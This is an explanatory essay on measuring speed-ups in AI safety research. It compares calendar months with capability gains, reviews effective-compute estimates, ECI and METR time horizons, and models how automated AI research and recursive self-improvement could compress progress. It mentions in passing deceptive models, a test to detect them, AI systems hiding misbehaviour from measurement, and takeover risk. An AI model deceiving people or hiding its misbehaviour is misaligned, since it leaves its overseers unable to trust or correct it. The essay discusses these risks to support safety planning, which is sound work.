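# Calendar Time or Capability Progress: How to Measure a Speed-Up in AI Safety Research

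## What it means to speed up safety research, and why the unit matters

AI safety research is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. It covers alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing. Capability research makes models stronger. The same companies do both, and the two compete for the same chips.

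People deciding which safety research to fund or work on need some way to compare projects. A popular one is to ask how much sooner a project made its result available, usually in months. Months work well as a unit as long as each one brings roughly as much AI progress as the last. But a month might contain far more progress than it does now if AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, or none if companies or governments pause development. In either case, getting a result six months sooner would mean something quite different from what it means today.

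### The date without the project

The claim "This project brought the result forward by six months" compares the recorded date the result came out with the *counterfactual date*, when it would have come out without the project. Nobody can observe the counterfactual date, so someone has to estimate it by looking at who else was working on the problem and how far they had got.

Suppose a team publishes a test for deception in language models on 1 January. The test shows when a model's answer contradicts what its internal computations represent as true. A second lab was already working on the same problem and would have published an equivalent test on 1 July, the counterfactual date. The team has made the test available six months earlier, which is a much smaller contribution than the test itself.

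In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that the value of a discovery is that of "having the information available earlier than it otherwise would have been". The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes and defends this passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014). Bostrom applied the idea to the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics. A medallist may show great skill in solving a famous problem but do the world little good if others would soon have solved it anyway. Getting an answer slightly earlier is worth much more when people use it immediately or when urgent further work builds on it.

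Safety questions are supposed to be urgent. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, contrasts them with many questions in mathematics and philosophy, where it matters little whether the answer comes now or later. A test for deception is of little use if it arrives after a deceptive model has caused harm. How much sooner a researcher's work brings an answer also varies enormously. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* advises researchers who want their work to matter to study "singular" discoveries, which nobody else was close to making, because a finding that someone else would soon have reached changes little. If no other lab was working on the deception test, it might have arrived years later without the first lab's work.

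Häggström noticed that, awkwardly, two papers can together bring a result forward under this definition even if neither does so on its own. Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture, a well-known problem, on the same day that Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced a different proof. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that the teams worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing to the first, and that without either paper mathematicians would have needed another ten years. Each paper on its own then brought the proof forward by nothing, because the other appeared the same day, but together they brought it forward by ten years.

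So the head starts from separate projects can't simply be added together. Each counterfactual date is estimated for one project, with everyone else's work held fixed, and it changes depending on what counts as the project. A funder who had paid for both proofs could claim a ten-year head start, although neither team could claim even a day. Likewise, if one foundation supports both labs in the deception example, the six-month figure understates the foundation's effect.

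Once the second lab sees the January paper, it will probably drop its own version and turn to something else, which then arrives sooner too. The reading-group guide calls this "replaceability", meaning that one person's work changes what other people do and when they do it. The six-month figure leaves out this effect, which may be the larger part of a big project's impact.

### Months and capability

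Bostrom's definition requires only an earlier date and a later one. It does not specify how to measure the distance between them, and there are two obvious candidates. The *calendar lead* is the number of months between a result's actual date and its counterfactual date. The *capability lead* is the growth in AI capability between those dates. For the deception test, the calendar lead is six months. The capability lead depends on how much progress AI developers made in those six months, so it needs its own unit.

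The usual choice is *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Increasing either one generally produces a stronger model. If a new training method gets from one chip what used to take two, effective compute doubles without anyone buying hardware. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors: software quality, computation per dollar, and dollars spent. Doubling all three increases effective compute eightfold.

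Because these quantities grow by multiplication, researchers count the growth in *orders of magnitude*, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and six are a factor of a million. The measure is imperfect, since nobody can infer a model's abilities directly from its effective compute, but it is good enough for laying out the problem.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* roughly estimates that effective compute is currently growing about 15-fold a year. That is 1.2 OOMs a year, or 0.1 OOM a month. Here is the deception test under three assumptions about what happens between 1 January and 1 July.

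| AI development, January to July | Pace | Calendar lead | Capability lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.1 OOM a month | 6 months | 0.6 OOM (about 4 times the effective compute) |
| Ten times as fast | 1 OOM a month | 6 months | 6 OOMs (a million times) |
| Fully paused | 0 | 6 months | 0 |

In the steady case the choice of unit hardly matters. Every month adds 0.1 OOM, so the capability lead is always the calendar lead times 0.1. A project with a twelve-month lead beats a project with a six-month lead by a factor of two on either measure, and arguing about which one to use would be like arguing about miles and kilometres. ("Steady" here means a constant number of OOMs a month. The raw quantity of effective compute is still growing exponentially.)

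At ten times the pace, developers go through a millionfold increase in the same six months. Without the project, they would have trained and used every model in that period with no test for deception. With the project, they have a test from the beginning, though a test built on January's models may not work on July's. The capability lead measures how much growth took place, and doesn't guarantee that the technique still works afterward.

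The paused case goes the other way. The strongest model on 1 July is the strongest model from 1 January, and the test arrives before anything stronger does, with or without the project. The capability lead is zero. (This assumes a complete stop. If companies halted their largest training runs but went on improving their algorithms, effective compute would keep creeping up.)

That doesn't obviously make the project worthless. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* considers a cautious coalition of developers that is some number of months ahead of its rivals. The coalition keeps that lead until going further would pose a significant risk of AI takeover, then stops advancing capabilities and puts all its effort into alignment. It has a limited number of months for that work. If the next piece of work can't start until the deception test exists, getting the test six months sooner would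 be very valuable to the coalition, even though the capability lead stays at zero.

### Why the pace might change

The main reason to expect a faster pace is *automated AI research*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats the idea broadly, as any use of AI to carry out parts of the research process: coming up with ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results. This ranges from a person asking a model to suggest hypotheses to teams of AI systems doing all of the research.

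Automating AI research differs from automating accountancy because a better model does better research, which produces the next model sooner. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes this feedback loop with two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The first is the *Automated Coder*, when AI fully automates software engineering, a large part of AI research. The second is *top-expert-dominating AI*, or TED-AI, when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time between the two is the takeoff period.

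When AI progress accelerates, bringing a safety result forward by three months can give a much larger capability lead at one point in a scenario than at another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the takeoff period with a capability index that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. At full speed, the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. A three-month lead therefore covers a tenth of the index on average in the first half, but half of the index at the very end, which is five times as much. These figures depend on the model's assumed parameters, and different parameters would give a different curve.

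The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experts as divided over whether automated research could dramatically speed up AI progress, but warns that if each advance also makes the next one easier, "decades of progress could happen in years". The tenfold pace in the table is a round number for illustration. Redwood Research's own guess, which it calls speculative, is about 6 OOMs of progress in the first year after AI fully automates the research inside a company, or five times the current rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the window between automated AI research and uncontrollably powerful AI might be a year or less. If so, a six-month calendar lead inside that window would cover at least half of it.

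### Three questions to keep apart

Early safety work may be worth more than it looks, because if AI progress accelerates, a month of head start on safety will soon cover more capability. This argument addresses how fast capability grows, but it also rests on unstated assumptions about two other questions.

A claim about how fast AI capability grows needs a stated baseline, because "ten times faster" is meaningless without one. It also needs to measure AI progress itself, which *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* separates from the speed of research labour. A company whose staff work five times as fast won't necessarily improve its models five times as fast, because experiments also need compute, and the chips have not sped up. The paper's rough guess is that a threefold speed-up in labour gives about a 1.6-fold speed-up in progress.

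The tenfold case in the table assumes that the second lab still publishes on 1 July, but that lab would have AI tools too. If the tools made its work ten times as fast, the calendar lead would shrink from six months to about 18 days, and the capability lead would fall back to 0.6 OOM, the same as in the steady case. If they sped up its safety work only threefold, the calendar lead would be two months and the capability lead 2 OOMs. On this measure, early work becomes more valuable only if safety research speeds up less than capability research does.

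Safety research may well speed up less than capabilities research. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety could be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. They also point out that AI progress could speed up "without similarly accelerating crucial human and institutional processes". But they leave the question open, and their paper mostly lists things companies could measure to settle it.

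The value of today's research also depends on what it contributes once AI does most of the work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simple models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain total amount of research, and whatever humans finish early reduces what is left to do. Six months of human work then looks small next to what AI will do later. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's research, and they get more out of it the better they understand the subject. An early result can then raise the value of everything that follows. A deception test could plausibly fit either model, since AI systems might have worked it out in an afternoon, or it might let people trust the AI systems' other results.

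The right measure depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose companies are already running models that sometimes deceive their users, and each month of use does some harm. The harm then depends on how many months the world spends without the test, so the calendar lead is the right measure, whether or not there is a pause. Suppose instead that the danger lies in training a model past some level of ability without knowing whether it is deceptive. The danger then depends on how much AI improves before the test arrives. Getting the test six months earlier would not reduce this danger during a pause, but could reduce it a lot if AI were improving at ten times the pace. Both kinds of danger could be present at once, and we cannot tell which is larger from how fast AI is improving.

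## Measuring capability progress

The deception test's capability lead of 0.6 OOM rested on a rough estimate that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and on a loose definition of "effective". Capability can replace months as a unit only if someone can measure it, and the people who have tried get very different answers.

### Effective compute

Developers count training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations their chips carry out while training a model. A training method includes the model's architecture, the training procedure and the data. Let Old(F) be the capability an older method reaches with F operations, and New(F) the capability a newer method reaches with the same F. The effective compute E of a model trained with the newer method is the amount the older method would need to match it:

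Old(E) = New(F)

The efficiency gain is effective compute (E) divided by the FLOP actually used (F). If a newer method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the capability that an older method reaches with 6 × 10²⁵, the effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the gain is 6. The gain can be interpreted only if the older method is named.

Running the older method at full scale to find E would be very expensive, so researchers mostly infer it from models that already exist. One way is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares OpenAI's GPT-3 with its much later gpt-oss-20b. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a standard knowledge test, which works out to a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. With so few models to compare, this method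 can go badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that is a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model instead. Their first problem was that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, go out of date within months or years because new models get nearly everything right. No single benchmark covers a long enough period. So they fitted one equation to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

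score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that took different tests can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models took both tests.

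Their second step relates capability to compute with the equation C = k × ln F + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps when the method stays the same, and b measures how good the method is. To estimate k, they needed groups of models that differed only in compute, and they found three: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the strongest models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For a fixed capability, that lowers ln F by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, a year, so the compute required falls about sixfold each year (e^1.77 ≈ 6).

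Twelve models from one company therefore determine the conversion from capability to compute. The Llama 2 models alone would give a rate of about 4× per year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone about 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

The Epoch AI essay compares their estimate with others, including an earlier one by Ho's group, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one by Aaron Scher. The essay's author, who worked on some of these estimates, adds a personal best guess.

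| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's group, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 0.5 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× | 0.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× | 0.8 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI essay, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1.0 |

(The last two ranges are 80% intervals and the others are 95% intervals, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.)

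These figures cover software only, whereas the 15-fold estimate also counts growth in physical compute. The essay's best-guess range puts six months of software progress at 0.15 to 0.85 OOM, so the deception test's capability lead could vary almost sixfold without any acceleration or change in its calendar lead.

### Points, hours and milestones

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, reports capability directly instead of converting it to compute. It uses the stitching method from the Rosetta Stone paper but rescales the numbers, so GPT-5 scores 2.65 in the paper and about 150 on the index. Because the zero point is arbitrary, only the gaps between scores are meaningful, and a model with 150 points isn't one and a half times as capable as a model with 100. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later change that gives the index better-justified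 uncertainty estimates.

METR measures a model's capability in hours of human work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. METR then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

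METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job. The human times come from people with about as little background on the project as a new hire. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

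The index in the takeoff model, which runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI, is a third kind of measure. It is convenient for models of catastrophe because its two ends are events people care about. But nobody can place today's models on it, because the scale starts at a milestone that hasn't been reached. The spacing between 0 and 1 is also assumed, so two forecasters could agree on when both milestones will arrive but disagree on when the index will reach 0.5.

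### 2024 to 2026 on two scales

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives ECI scores of 142 for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. These scores imply gains of about 12 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and 15 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. An Epoch AI data insight from September 2026 puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

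The rate looks steady partly because of where the period starts. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress on their scale nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in made-up data that had none. The latest score is above what the trend before Astra predicted. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 174 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, but one model is weak evidence for a new rate.

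METR's horizons grew exponentially over the same period. In its January 2026 figures, the 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). METR (2026) fitted the trend over three windows with the same end point and got a different doubling time for each.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth in six months |
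|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 3.6× | 1.9× |
| 2023 onward | 131 days | 6.9× | 2.6× |
| 2024 onward | 89 days | 17× | 4.1× |

A project with a six-month lead is ahead by slightly less than one doubling or slightly more than two, depending on which years the analyst includes.

The same models can show steady progress when plotted by capability score and exponential growth when plotted by time horizon. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores (C) with METR's time horizons and found that horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58) fits well, so adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. At their average trend of 0.55 units a year, horizons become about 7.6 times as long each year, doubling roughly every four months.

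The horizon figures also change when METR changes its tests or analysis. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 137 minutes on the original tasks and 214 minutes in January 2026, after METR revised the set. In March, a correction to the analysis cut recent models' horizons by up to a fifth, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set. The January revision raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Once a model solves almost every task, few hard ones remain to show where its success rate drops to half.

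METR replaced the task set in November. The new report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but the doubling time implies roughly tenfold growth a year, which is between the 2023 and 2024 fits. An earlier blog post, *METR Time Horizons*, also put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, with a return to a slower pace expected in 2026 or 2027.

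### Objections to a single scale

The definition of effective compute assumes that the older method could match the newer one's performance with enough compute. But the older method might level off below that performance, in which case there is no E and the new model's effective compute is undefined.

Even where E exists, a change of method can make its growth look huge or tiny, depending on which method is the standard. Suppose doubling compute under a new method helps as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Three doublings would then count as 9 OOMs of progress by the old method's standard and 0.9 OOM by the new one's.

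*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to track *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, but Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of the gains to later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure.

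Another problem is that some improvements help only at large scale. The Epoch AI essay describes experiments comparing the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though this extrapolates across at least five OOMs that nobody tested. If gains grow with scale, a single efficiency figure can't describe a method, and multiplying the gains from better software by the gains from more chips counts some progress twice. Ho and colleagues assume that gains are the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to check.

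Much of the progress may also come from data. Developers now filter their training data heavily, generate some of it artificially, and train small models on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities using 3% of its training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency depends on a larger model already trained, so it does not make the strongest existing model any stronger. Counting distilled models could therefore overstate a capability lead.

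The most basic objection is that general capability may have no natural scale. Treating hours as the unit leads to odd results. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months later, at about 12. By that count, one version update added more capability than all earlier AI progress. The ECI looks more sensible, but its spacing comes from assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

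Models also have different strengths. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, and set a record on the mathematics benchmarks. Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering, 167 to 164. Which one ranks higher overall depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index contains.

All these scales favour work that a computer can mark, and models do worse on other work. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on real internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, while the benchmark figure for Astra is about a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that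 charts based on benchmarks badly overstate the length of tasks AI can handle in real work, and that the gap is growing.

### What a usable unit has to state

People who want to use capability as a unit can accept most of these objections. For many purposes, the unit only has to put events in the right order and track what matters for the question. If a safety team wants to know whether the deception test will exist before the first model that can work unsupervised for a week, it needs to be able to recognise such a model when it appears, but it doesn't need to know how much "general capability" lies between that model and the one before.

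This works for questions about order. It is less useful to a funder choosing between a project that brings a result forward from GPT-5 to GPT-4o and one that brings a result forward from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5. The funder needs to know which gap is bigger, and the answer may depend on the scale. The best option is to choose a scale that fits the danger, such as hours of unsupervised work for a model that might misbehave while nobody is checking, and to see whether the ranking holds on another scale.

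A capability figure therefore needs to come with its measure, baseline period and uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026): on a benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier years may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure properly.

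The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once in the spring of 2026 and that its rate was otherwise unchanged.

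A complete claim about the deception test would be something like "the test arrived about 0.5 OOM of software progress early (80% interval of 0.15 to 0.85 OOM), measured against the training methods in use that January and assuming efficiency grows tenfold a year."

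## How automated AI research changes the capability gained per month

The claim about the deception test holds only while efficiency keeps growing about tenfold a year. That rate could rise well above tenfold if AI systems take over more of the research behind those gains, or drop if the supply of chips grows more slowly.

### The research loop

AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

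Automated AI research can speed itself up. A better model gets more research done in a day. That research leads to better algorithms and training data, so the same chips yield more effective compute. The company can then train a stronger model or run more copies of the one it has, either of which speeds up the next round of research. If the process needs no human help, researchers call it *recursive self-improvement* (RSI).

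Whether the loop accelerates or dies out depends on how much of each improvement carries over to the next round. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate this by multiplying the *elasticities* around the loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% better model gets 0.9% more research done, and that 1% more research makes the next model 0.8% better. The product is 0.72, so a 10% improvement leads to a further 7.2%, then about 5.2%, and so on, for a total of about 36%. If the product were above 1, each round would be bigger than the one before.

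By the paper's back-of-the-envelope calculation, the real loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but they seem to be getting stronger. AI can contribute substantially even when a loop dies out. In the example, such a loop turned 10% into 36%.

So a company could see much faster progress without any runaway process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. How fast models are improving is therefore poor evidence about whether the feedback has become self-amplifying.

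### Faster researchers and faster progress

The *labour multiplier* is how many times faster researchers work than they would without AI. The *capability multiplier* is how many times faster AI capability advances than a stated baseline pace. The second is almost always smaller, because labour is only one input to better software, and better software is only one input to better models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a capability multiplier of 2. Suppose chips and software each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, and the number of chips keeps growing at its old rate. Software then has to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate, since (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. If software used to supply two thirds of the growth, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

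Better software takes researchers to come up with ideas and chips to test them. Cotra treats the two as equally important and combines them with a standard formula in economics, the *Cobb–Douglas* function:

research output = √(labour × compute for experiments)

If the compute for experiments stays the same, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Doubling the pace of capability progress therefore takes roughly 4 to 9 times the labour.

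Cotra then raises this to about 10. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs more and more labour to keep up the doubled pace, and it can't hire people that quickly. She stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. She means a tenfold multiplier to be more like giving each researcher ten working days per calendar day, rather than nine assistants.

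This gap makes it easy to misread company reports. Anthropic has described an eightfold increase in the code it produces, while the system card for its Mythos model put the overall speed-up in research and development "well short of" twofold. These can both be true because writing code is only part of a researcher's job, and faster researchers still have to wait for chips.

### Does compute put a ceiling on the speed-up?

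In the Cobb–Douglas formula, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. That looks doubtful at the extremes. A company with a million brilliant AI researchers and only enough chips for a few experiments might find most of them waiting in a queue. Economists have a more general formula, with *constant elasticity of substitution*, that allows for this:

Y = [α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

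L is research labour and K is the compute available for experiments, both as multiples of today's amounts. Y is how many times faster software improves. The weight on labour, α, is 0.5 if labour and compute matter equally today. The substitution parameter ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches Cobb–Douglas. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits the gains from adding more of the other.

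If ρ = −0.2, compute stays at today's level (K = 1) and labour grows without limit, then L^−0.2, which is 1 divided by the fifth root of L, shrinks towards zero. Only the 0.5 from compute remains inside the brackets, and 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^−5 = 32. The company's software therefore can't improve more than about 30 times as fast as today, however many researchers it adds.

| Labour multiplier | ρ = 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
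|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 900 | 30 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

These figures are for software progress. If half of AI progress comes from growth in chips, and that growth doesn't speed up, the capability multipliers are a little over half as large.

A ceiling of 32 matters less than it seems, because a company would need about 14,000 times today's labour to get halfway there. The choice of ρ makes a big difference well before that. With 900 times the labour, software improves 30 times as fast in one column and about 5 times in another. With 10 times the labour, the columns differ little, so even a company that measured its current speed-up quite precisely would learn little about the ceiling.

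Critics object to applying the formula so far from any data. In one thought experiment, a world has all of today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal person. Using the formula with ρ = −0.4, Bob could conclude that billions of superhuman colleagues would speed up his field less than sixfold. But a few thousand ordinary people would obviously speed it up much more.

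Defenders can answer that α should not be 0.5 for Bob, because he has far more chips than he could ever use and is limited only by labour. AI companies today pay researchers very high salaries and also want more chips, which suggests that both are scarce. This is a fair reply, but it relies on a coincidence. Companies' compute has been growing much faster than their research staff, so any balance between the two would be brief, and it would have to be happening now.

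The history of the field is stronger evidence against a low ceiling. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the current boom, the compute available for experiments grew by about 8 orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by perhaps 3 or 4. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, the shortage of labour would have made extra chips nearly useless by now. Companies would also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, which doesn't seem to have happened. The simple formula fits this history only if ρ is above −0.2 and the ceiling is above 30.

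A modified version of the argument is more defensible. Small experiments may teach researchers little about large models, so progress may depend on how many *near-frontier* experiments a company can run, each using, say, 1% of the compute of its largest training run. Training runs have grown about as fast as companies' total compute, or faster, so the number of these experiments a company can run has hardly changed, and the enormous growth in chips is no longer evidence against the formula. Critics reply that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so algorithmic progress should have slowed if large experiments were the bottleneck. It might not have slowed, though, if each leading company raised its spending enough to keep running the same number of large experiments.

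Another thought experiment imagines a company that has OpenAI's chips but whose staff think ten times as slowly, and whose best employee is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If that company would make progress about a tenth as fast, then a company whose staff were ten times as fast, and all as good as OpenAI's best, should get something like a tenfold speed-up. Otherwise faster thinking would have to stop helping at almost exactly the human level. Defenders of a ceiling on the speed-up can reply that the slow company couldn't write enough code to keep its chips busy, so compute would never limit it as it limits researchers today. But even slow staff could set spare chips to search automatically through thousands of model designs. This makes a ceiling as low as five or six times look hard to defend, although nobody has shown that there is no ceiling.

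Besides compute, research could be held back by *serial time*, the time taken by experiments that each have to wait for the result of the one before. Adding workers doesn't shorten it. If a discovery takes 50 such experiments and each one runs for a week, it takes most of a year, however many researchers there are. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also considers whether the time needed to train each new model could become a bottleneck. Better researchers could get by with fewer steps or design shorter experiments, and other sciences haven't reached a point where extra effort achieves nothing. Still, waiting for results probably limits the pace somewhat, and buying more chips of the same speed wouldn't remove that limit.

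### How much progress could fit into a year

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, tries to quantify what happens once AI fully automates AI research. Its model starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives a labour multiplier of 900. The model assumes that from then on the number of chips stays constant and nobody pauses for safety checks or legal review. The result depends on three uncertain quantities.

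| Quantity | What it measures | Range used |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | How much faster software improves once AI takes over | 2 to 32 times (median 8) |
| Returns to research (r) | Whether progress then speeds up (r above 1) or slows down (r below 1) | 0.4 to 3.6 (median 1.2) |
| Distance to the limit | How much more efficient AI software could become | 6 to 16 OOMs |

Forethought based its estimate of the initial speed-up partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked for the overall speed-up in AI progress, they gave answers from 2 to 20 times, with an average of about 5, which Forethought converted to 10 times for software alone. When they were asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, their answers came to about 14 times overall, or 28 for software. Forethought also used a figure from the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario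 of rapid AI progress. Researchers interviewed for that scenario thought a tenth of the compute would slow them by 40%, which implies a speed-up of about 21 times.

Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on r, the returns to research. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p reflects how much researchers get in each other's way when they work in parallel. If p is 0.5, for example, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last when r is 1.2, and about 9% more when r is 0.8. In the model, r also falls as software approaches its limit, until progress stops.

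Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. At least three years of AI progress at the recent pace fitted into one year or less in about 60% of runs, and into four months or less in about 40%. At least ten years of progress fitted into one year or less in about 20% of runs, and into four months or less in about 10%.

The 60% figure mostly reflects the initial speed-up. At the median, software improves 8 times as fast, so a year at that pace would produce eight years of software progress. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so this counts as four years of overall progress. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one would require software to improve 20 times as fast on average. Progress would usually have to keep accelerating after the initial jump, and software would need more than 10 orders of magnitude of room to improve.

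These percentages are only as reliable as the ranges behind them, and most of those ranges are guesses. Forethought applies the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to its own model and says the distance to the limit is especially uncertain. The 60% and 20% are best read as the calculated consequences of Forethought's opinions about three unknown numbers. The model also holds the number of chips constant, which makes its forecast too slow, and leaves out human checks, which makes it too fast.

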